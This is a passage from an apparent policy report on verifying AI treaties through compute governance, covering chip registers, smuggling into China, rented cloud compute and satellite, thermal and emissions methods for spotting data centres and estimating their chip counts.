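Koopmanschap and Barten have a better reply, which is that if inspectors follow every chip from the factory, they can lower the threshold and still know where the chips are, although they will have more owners to deal with. Secret chip factories would become more feasible at low thresholds, but they would still be easier to find than the small clusters they supplied.

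This reply covers only specialised AI chips. If algorithms improve enough for people to train dangerous models on pooled gaming GPUs, the register would have to include hardware in millions of homes. To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls. Regulators would eventually have to give up either that safeguard or the fixed limit on capability.

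### Smuggling

The US government already uses export controls to try to keep chips from a determined buyer, China, with poor results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's computing power and roughly a third of China's. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two approaches. The first adds up the chips that indictments and journalists say left legitimate channels, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second estimates sales by dealers inside China. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but the first depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with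 tax evasion. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips. Epoch AI based part of its model on that estimate, so it offers little independent support.

Trade statistics are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through routes including university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

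On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that Nvidia chips had been smuggled, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules.

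Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Huang told the senators that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to check. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company, though it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating.

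The Megaspeed case supports the argument only in part. The seller was able to compare the number of chips it had delivered with the number it found on inspection, which was 50,000 lower. Copied software can't be checked this way. But nobody outside Megaspeed has established where the 50,000 chips are, and the inspectors needed Megaspeed's permission to look.

Export controls are also harder to enforce than a treaty would be in one respect, because dealers in China can legally sell the chips in the open. If China had signed a treaty, its police and customs officers would have to help enforce it, unless the state itself was cheating. Nobody currently tracks chips systematically after they are sold.

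The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would start to change that by requiring a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The options include inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips.

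The choice of option matters. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a single option would satisfy the version of the bill a House committee passed in March, and that its audits need only be "periodic", so an owner could prepare for them. In November, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

### Chips sold before tracking begins

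A register that starts at the factory misses the millions of chips already in use. Governments would have to declare those when they joined an agreement, and inspectors would have to look for any that a government left out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would need to do this search only once if the tracking of new chips worked, because no new chips could reach hidden sites.

Chips sold before the start date would matter less over time. New computing capacity has been doubling about every nine months. If that continued, those chips would make up half of the world's computing power after nine months and an eighth after 27. Old chips also stop being used to train frontier models. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

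However, a treaty could remove much of this benefit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap chip production, so the old chips would remain a large share of the total for longer. A cheat also needs only enough chips for the job, however small a share of the world's stock they are. One percent of the million or so chips that may be unaccounted for is 10,000. If those were H100s in one cluster, they could pass the draft treaty's training limit in little more than a day at peak speed.

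### Rented chips

The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their compute from cloud companies, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives Epoch AI's separate estimates of who uses AI chips. Companies can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of it from domestic companies and from remote access to chips abroad. US rules generally permit such access, subject to limits on the final use and checks against sanctions lists. Even a perfect register of chips in China would miss the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

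Renting does, however, make monitoring easier for a regulator with authority over the cloud company. The company already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills on that basis, and it can cut a customer off at once. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A customer can still divide a large job among several companies, each of which sees only part of it. To detect this, the companies would have to pool their records, across borders if necessary.

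### What the chips are doing

A count of chips gives only an upper limit on how much training their owner could do. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe a kind of bookkeeping in which the owner accounts for enough chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden training run.

The standard is hard to meet. At peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so to rule out such a run, its owner would have to account convincingly for more than 96 percent of them. Because a cheat could spread the run over many months, unexplained use over a year would have to stay below about 0.3 percent.

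Whether the tools for this exist is the subject of Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 proposed hardware measures by how close they are to working. The measures for monitoring chip use come out like this:

| Measure | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Each covers one company and no privately run hardware |
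| Electricity metering | Usable now, for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that classifies what chips are doing | Usable now, if the owner cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work among companies |
| Tamper-resistant counters on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

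The classification software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody in those trials was trying to fool it. H100 chips already contain counters that record operations, which Nvidia built for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a cheat, who could access them through the chip's control software.

Ansari's main finding is that the measures treaties most need are the furthest from ready. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years after work begins in earnest. He argues that no chip will be impossible to tamper with, so inspectors should settle for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals.

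Cruder measures are available in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could send text to users but could not exchange the much larger volumes of data that a joint training run requires. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. As a last resort, they could have the owner switch off the chips.

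### Privacy, trade and power

Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could expose personal data and company secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reserving these controls for risks that governments have to prevent in advance, and periodically reviewing which chips the rules cover.

The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, given who owns and supplies the chips. Five American companies own most of the world's computing power, and nearly all the companies the supply chain depends on are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Whoever runs a system that tracks every chip from the factory could also use it to control who gets them.

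China has already responded to US export controls by making its own chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop it from developing advanced AI. A separate Chinese supply chain also makes monitoring harder, because inspectors at TSMC would not see the chips it produces. Ansari warns that the period when chip production is concentrated enough for hardware controls to work is shrinking, and may end by the time the controls are ready. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests otherwise, at least until 2028, but it depends on export controls keeping foreign memory out of China, and those controls also gave China a reason to build its own supply chain.

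## What does an AI data centre look like from above?

An overhead image of a data centre shows only the buildings and the equipment outside them, because the chips are under a roof. At the largest sites that equipment is hard to miss, because cooling many thousands of chips takes a lot of machinery. How much detail an analyst can see depends on the camera.

### Cameras, prices and clouds

Most of the images are electro-optical, meaning they record reflected sunlight, as ordinary photographs do. Their resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels and photograph the same place about every five days. A building of 100,000 square metres fills about 1,000 of those pixels, which is enough to see when builders clear the land and when a roof appears. A cooling unit appears as a smudge at best.

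Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell finer images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a professional imagery analyst, recommends pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller for identifying substations, generators and similar features. Epoch AI's *Methodology* recommends 30 centimetres or finer for counting the fans on cooling units. The cooling tower fans at a Google data centre in Omaha are 5.5 metres across, so each spans about 18 pixels at that resolution, while a one-metre fan would span about three.

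Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution picture of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Monthly pictures of one site could therefore cost from a few thousand to several tens of thousands of dollars a year. Google Earth shows older high-resolution images for free, but users can't choose the date. Commercial satellites pass often enough that a buyer can nearly always get a picture. However, Epoch AI notes that high-resolution images of the sites it tracks are sporadic, which limits how precisely it can date the start of construction.

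Cloud hides a site from all these cameras. If a place is cloudy on 70 percent of passes and the satellite returns every five days, analysts get a usable picture about every 17 days on average. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night because they send out microwaves and record the echo. The Federation of American Scientists leaves radar to future research, so how well it can identify cooling units or generators is still uncertain.

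Thermal infrared imagery records the heat that surfaces give off. The American Landsat 8 satellite carries a thermal sensor with 100-metre pixels. It covers the globe every 16 days, or every 8 days together with Landsat 9, according to HAQAST (2026), a NASA applied-science team. The British company SatVu offers thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, about 800 of which would fit into one Landsat pixel.

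Aircraft and drones can capture centimetre-scale detail and photograph a building from the side. But a government can close its airspace to them, which it cannot do to satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this weakens aerial surveillance most against states, which are also the most likely owners of large hidden sites.

| Source | Pixel size | How often | Price | Shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
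| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | About every 5 days | Free | Cleared land, large roofs |
| Commercial satellites | 50 cm | On request, in clear weather | From $15 per km² | Halls, substations, rows of generators |
| Best commercial satellites | 30 cm or finer | On request, in clear weather | Up to several hundred dollars per km² | Fans on cooling units |
| Landsat thermal | 100 m | Every 8 to 16 days | Free | Whether a large area is warm |
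| SatVu thermal | 3.5 m | Up to 20 times a day planned | Commercial | Warm roofs and cooling equipment |
| Aircraft and drones | Centimetres | On request, with airspace access | Varies | Single turbines and generators, hot or cold |

### Telling a data centre from a warehouse or a factory

The main halls are usually the largest buildings in the area, with flat, pale roofs. Distribution warehouses look much the same, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what surrounds them. A building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation around a data centre.

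Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water and have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers blow outside air over coils of refrigerant, so they are long boxes with many small fans. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each box has 24 fans. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so only their cooling towers are visible. The number and size of the units give a rough idea of how much power the site can use.

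Backup generators are narrow boxes in neat rows along the halls. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, though they may have exhaust stacks. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are bigger, and their cylindrical stacks look like circles from overhead. A substation is typically a grey slab with transformers, thin steel frames and power lines. There may be a switchyard next to it, which looks similar but has no transformers because it reroutes power without changing the voltage.

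None of these features is unusual on its own, but cooling equipment that is too big for its building can reveal a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers next to a building that small would be odd. This sign is no help in spotting a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which can manage with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

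Factories are harder to rule out than warehouses because many also need a substation and heavy cooling. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect that satellites may struggle to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, and are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Bitcoin mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI data centres because they also house many computers that give off a lot of heat.

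Epoch AI usually has a lead before it looks at an image, which makes its task easier than finding a site without a lead. For instance, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large patch of recently cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

### No standard design

Companies design their data centres differently, so it helps to know what each company's buildings look like. Amazon's standard hall can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so an analyst who relied on visible cooling units would miss it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. xAI's Colossus in Memphis is unusual in having both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

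Even specialists misidentify equipment. When Epoch AI first examined Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The absurd result exposed the error, but a mistake that led to a plausible number could easily go unnoticed.

Substations vary by country. In China they often stand inside a rectangular building, with only the cables showing, and in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates operators may put them indoors to control the temperature. The power supply may also be off-site. The gas plant for xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is about 1.5 kilometres away, across the state line in Mississippi. Conversely, a substation next to a data hall may serve neighbouring sites instead.

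### Watching a building go up

Construction is easier to follow than operation because it changes large areas of ground. The Federation of American Scientists gives a sequence of building stages that analysts can check against dated images. Builders clear the site, lay out the data halls, pour foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof, clad the walls, and install the cooling equipment and substations. They then commission the site by testing the systems and starting them up.

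Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show cleared land and roofs. Foundations and steel need a sharper image, and cooling equipment needs the sharpest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* is specific enough to record, from one image, that two buildings were about half roofed and the foundation of a third was half finished. The floor is also visible for a short period before the roof goes on, and the layout of the foundations might then show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. The Federation suggests this possibility but does not test it.

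Its main test case is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the project on 15 October 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said that work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, which confirms that work had started.

On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows bare ground where the eastern part of the building was to stand. Because of that gap, the image alone is not quite conclusive. But images from 28 May and 10 June show builders still working on the foundations, and on 22 August the steel was only nearing completion, with the eastern end still exposed. The Federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". If Khazna meant the frame of the whole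 building, the claim was at least four months premature.

In October 2024, Khazna expected the data centre to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. Data centres normally take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the first date was doubtful even without satellite images. The images add evidence from the site, and four of the eight images the Federation used for its timeline would have been enough to detect the discrepancy.

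### How many American projects are late?

The same method can cover a whole country's construction projects. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that nearly 40 percent of US data centre projects due for completion that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The figure came from SynMax, which sells satellite analysis to the energy and shipping industries. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* explains that SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compares them with permits, company statements and interviews.

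Oracle is building a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due for delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic. At a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, also linked to OpenAI, one building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all replied that their projects were on schedule. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that SynMax found 60 percent of the projects due in 2027 had not been started.

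The pictures are good evidence about individual sites, but the 40 percent figure is an April forecast for the rest of the year. It depends on which projects SynMax counted and which deadlines it used, since a company may meet the deadline in its contract but miss the one in its press release.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, show how much an estimate of delays can depend on which projects it includes. Writing for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival dataset, they dispute Sightline Climate's estimate that about half of the capacity due in 2026 faces delay or cancellation, arguing that it counts speculative announcements that were never going to open that year. For example, one developer promised 300 MW in 2026 at a planned 5 GW campus, but satellite images show no physical progress there. SemiAnalysis's own forecast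 for the data centres that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1 percent in six months.

Satellite analysts can also miss work that is under way. SynMax first reported no visible clearing at a 40 MW project near Glasgow. According to SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report (Clone)*, the company's analysts later checked their archive and found that builders had cleared the land in January 2026 and that the first structures had appeared on 24 June. The site was so compact that the early work fell below the company's detection threshold. If such misses are common, estimates of the share of projects running late will be too high.

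### Is anybody home?

A finished data centre may stand idle for months. In visible light, the only signs of activity may be parked cars, which show that staff are there but not that the computers are on. Thermal images could show whether the computers are running, and a site in Vineland, New Jersey, has become an accidental test of this.

The cloud company Nebius uses the Vineland data centre to supply Microsoft. According to Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*, Nebius reported delivering the first two instalments of computing capacity on time, in November 2025 and February 2026. Analysts who relied on the visible equipment broadly agreed that the site was in use. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw from the chillers that the first 50 MW phase was still incomplete in mid-December and estimated that it was finished in January or February. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) counts roughly 30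 chillers in an April image and concludes that 50 MW of IT power had been running since early in the year.

SynMax flew a thermal drone over the site on 9 March and found the cooling units in place but cold (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*). On 3 June they were still cold, and the analysts attributed warm patches on the roof to sunshine. SynMax's *Still Cold* calls the absence of heat "a definitive finding, not a marginal one". (The same report puts the heat from a 50 MW data centre at 50 to 170 MW, depending on its PUE. The upper figure would need a PUE of 3.4, when 1.4 is a normal assumption for a site like this.) On 25 June, parts of the cooling equipment were warm and 25 of the 62 gas generators nearby had hot exhaust stacks.

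In August, Floodlight, a non-profit newsroom, checked independently with its own thermal drone and found at least 45 of the 62 generators running. New Jersey's environmental regulator confirmed that it had issued no permits for them. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* also reports that the first generators appear to have been switched on in October, according to maintenance logs. Neighbours had complained about a hum since November.

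Thermal drones can show which machines are hot at a given moment, and someone who does not sell thermal data has confirmed this. It is still unclear when Vineland began operating. The logs and the hum are hard to reconcile with a site that was completely cold in March and early June, but a drone flight captures less than a day, and SynMax's first two reports describe only the halls, about 500 metres from the generators. Perhaps the generators ran for tests, or the computers were installed and mostly idle. A site's chillers indicate its cooling capacity but are a poor guide to whether any of it is in use.

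All the Vineland heat readings came from drones, and there is much less evidence for satellites. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which uses 700 MW according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. That is much easier to detect than 50 MW at Vineland. SatVu also promises monitoring in any weather, but cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

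SatVu made these claims in January 2026, before it launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March. DataCentreNews UK reports a plan for up to 20 passes a day, but this depends on a constellation that does not exist yet. Resolution is another limit. The Vineland generators are about the size of a tractor-trailer, narrower than one 3.5-metre pixel, so a satellite image could probably show that the generator yard was hot but not how many machines were running. The Federation of American Scientists thinks useful signatures would likely be visible at this resolution, and recommends research to find out.

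Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have used free Landsat imagery instead. HAQAST (2025) presents images of a data centre in Atlanta from the first half of 2022, in which the building is visibly warmer than its surroundings. However, a large roof gets warm in the sun whatever is underneath it, and the images cover only one site, with no warehouse for comparison and no image from before the computers were on. The blogger Masley raises a related objection to research on whether data centres heat the land around them: satellites measure surface temperature, and in a built-up area the surface is often a roof.

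Scher and Thiergart suggest getting around this by tracking how a building's temperature changes over the day. Because the chips run day and night, a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range while ordinary buildings warm up and cool down. This would require several images of the same building at different hours, preferably including some after dark, and images of ordinary buildings for comparison.

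### Counting turbines in Memphis

Some rules limit equipment that is visible from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus. In spring 2025, photographs from a flight commissioned to inspect the site showed 35, which the Federation calls a clear violation. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

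The Federation concludes that xAI was keeping to its limit, and the number of turbines on that day was within it. It also argues that a satellite image could have revealed the 35 turbines, which is plausible because turbines are large and stand in the open. But they were found from an aircraft, in a country where a private group can hire one and fly over the site.

Counting turbines does not show what they emit, and emissions became the issue at Colossus 2. In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with catalysts that remove most nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, from the exhaust. Construction fell behind, and the site relied on temporary turbines instead. Of the 69 there in late July, only 14 had catalysts.

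Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured the pollution with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. Its pixels, at 2 by 4.5 kilometres, are too coarse to show a building or a turbine, but it can measure the nitrogen dioxide in the air above each patch of ground. The researchers rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged two weeks of them at a time to bring out the faint plume, and subtracted the city's usual pollution. When they tested the method on seven American power plants with monitors in their stacks, its estimates were too low by a factor of about 1.8, so they corrected for that.

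The plume first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. After February 2026 it averaged 870, give or take 165, which is around 19 times the roughly 47 that the permitted turbines would emit (95 percent range: 11 to 26 times). A neighbouring power plant can't explain the difference, because its own monitors recorded only about 21 kilograms an hour.

This is the most careful published measurement of an AI site's activity from orbit, and it worked only because the turbines emitted so much pollution. Gauld and colleagues calculate that TEMPO would have detected nothing if the turbines had emitted 47 kilograms an hour. The method would not detect a data centre of the same size that ran on clean turbines or grid power.

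## How is an image turned into an estimate of computing power?

Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, which cooling equipment must carry out of the building. The size of that equipment therefore indicates how much power the computers can use, whether the site runs on grid power or turbines. Epoch AI first uses the equipment to calculate the site's power in megawatts, mostly from the image. It then converts the megawatts into a number of chips, relying mostly on what the researchers know about the owner.

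### From fans to megawatts

An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and the fans on each, and measures how wide the fans are and how much floor space a unit takes up. To turn these features into a capacity, Epoch AI gathered manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict how much heat a unit can remove. For air-cooled chillers the formula uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a formula of their own. Two more steps give the power:

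IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and facility power. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, for example, 140 MW of cooling would mean the computers can draw between 100 and 140 MW.

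Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling formula. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling from these figures, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons a minute, so this flow corresponds to 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW. The two estimates differ by less than 1 percent.

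This match tests only the cooling step. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the usual assumption for Google, 210.5 MW of cooling would serve between 175 and 210 MW of IT equipment. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building and doesn't explain the gap. Spare towers might account for some of it, as might towers that Google sized for more powerful chips later on. An analyst who applied the formula to the image alone would have estimated more than twice the listed IT power.

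### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI guesses which chips are inside a building based on who owns them. It estimates which chips each company has bought and when, and assumes they go into service about three months after the sale. A Google building that opened in early 2026 would therefore hold a mix of the company's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, and a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025 would hold Nvidia B200s.

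This could become circular, because some of the ownership figures come from analysing the data centres. For instance, the researchers worked out how many chips xAI owns from its data centres. They say they use only the ownership data that has other sources.

Once they have settled on a chip, they estimate the quantity:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the equipment outside it. For non-Nvidia chips, the researchers use a combined factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 system.

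Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and is full of H100 servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 1.45 kilowatts per chip, and dividing 100 megawatts by that gives about 69,000 chips. If the estimate of IT power is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the building could hold from 49,000 to 96,000 chips.

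The last step multiplies the number of chips by the peak 8-bit speed of each and divides by that of one H100. The result can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that works only when many of the numbers are zero, so Epoch AI halves the quoted speeds. Also, "GB200" strictly means a package with two GPUs, but people in the industry often use it for one GPU.

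The choice of chip can affect the estimate more than any error in counting fans. At Omaha, all five existing and planned buildings have the same estimated IT power of 79 MW. Epoch AI puts the first, which opened in 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents and the fifth, which it expects in 2028, at about 401,000, or about ten times as much computing power per megawatt.

| Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW of IT power |
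|---|---|
| Google TPUs, first Omaha building (2024) | 51,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, Abilene | 124,000 |
| Google TPUs, third Omaha building (2026) | 141,000 |
| Google TPUs, fifth Omaha building (forecast for 2028) | 508,000 |

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees about the value of broad estimates, but concedes that images cannot show the chips. Heim and Pilz were right about chip type, but estimates of power have held up better than they expected, at least for capacity.

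### How large are the errors?

The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity may be as much as twice or as little as half what the cooling formula predicts, depending on the conditions it runs under. The Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can count the fans but cannot tell how fast they turn.

In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI found the actual cooling capacity of two sites and calls its estimates for them near-perfect. Where it had some other reference value, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that value. However, the researchers had tuned the model partly on these reference data, and the largest error was larger before they did. The range is therefore better evidence of how well the model fits sites they already knew about than of how accurate it would be for a new one. Some of the reference values were also estimates,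 such as IT power calculated from the number of chips.

Their additional analysis suggests a more cautious figure, with 80 percent of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported 86 sites in September 2026, so at that rate the estimates for about 17 of them would be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Even an error of a factor of 1.4 could hide many chips from a treaty inspector. If a government declared 69,000 H100s at the 100 MW site above but had 96,000, the cooling equipment would not clearly contradict the declaration. The extra 27,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit on training, in about five hours at their peak 8-bit speed, or about ten at the 16-bit speed that the treaty uses. Such errors would partly cancel out in a total for many sites, unless the formula is wrong in the same direction everywhere.

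xAI's Colossus 2 offers a better test than the tuned reference data, because a company document gives precise figures. In an image from 8 September 2025, analysts counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, described the site in its S-1 filing, the document a company submits before it sells shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this to mean the servers alone, which makes 239 MW of IT power after adding the 14 percent overhead. On that reading, the chiller estimate was 16 percent too low.

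The filing also helps clarify the ambiguous chip name. If the 110,000 processors are single GPUs, each accounts for 1.9 kilowatts of server power. Abilene's figure is about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, so SpaceX was almost certainly counting single GPUs, not pairs.

By June 2026 Colossus 2 was several times larger. The researchers estimated its IT power at about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the power supply, 10 and 5 percent below the 946 MW that Epoch AI derived from the filing. They already knew some of the company's announcements, so this was not a blind test, but the close agreement is encouraging.

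An image also proved more accurate than a public claim about the same site. Elon Musk had announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but in January 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite imagery showed only 350 MW of cooling. The filing fits the image much better than it fits the announcement, because its first two clusters total 430 MW of server power and Epoch AI dates the second to April.

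### When the cooling is misread or missing

These results depend on identifying the equipment correctly. The model assigns 30 MW to one Omaha cooling tower but less than 2 MW to one chiller at Colossus 2. Evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air over a coil, so large fans on an air-cooled unit provide much less cooling than similar fans on a tower. That difference explains the impossible 1.5 GW that Epoch AI first calculated for Microsoft's Fairwater site. A second source, such as the size of the substation, is the best protection against less obvious misreadings.

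Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. Estimates for those buildings have to come from documents or from what is known about the chips. A builder who wanted to mislead analysts might copy the design.

### Six estimates for one building at Abilene

Epoch AI had six sources for the power of a single building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others were calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips. Their values for the whole building at peak ranged from 139 to 190 MW. The researchers chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy value, which makes about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings, within a full range of 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

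Company statements support the lower end of that range. The developer, Crusoe, had disclosed 50,000 GPUs and 103 MW of IT power per building. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered to the customer, which is also 103 MW each. With a peak PUE of about 1.4, each building would draw roughly 147 MW in total. Crusoe and Oracle are partners in the project, so they are not independent sources, but they had little reason to agree on a wrong figure.

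The images of Abilene were most useful for establishing the timeline, but they led the researchers to count two buildings as in use before they were. An image from 24 March 2026 showed the third and fourth buildings looking complete. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated the site's running capacity at 0.6 GW, assuming that four buildings were in use. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. That is the IT power of two buildings, or about 0.3 GW with cooling and other loads, so Epoch AI halved its figure. It now estimates that the other two buildings started up in late May.

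In the March image, fewer cars stood beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two, which Epoch AI now reads as a sign that the third and fourth were still starting up. Epoch AI had no date from Oracle for the last two buildings, so it assumed they would take as long to finish as the third building had taken from a similar stage. This gave an estimate of early November.

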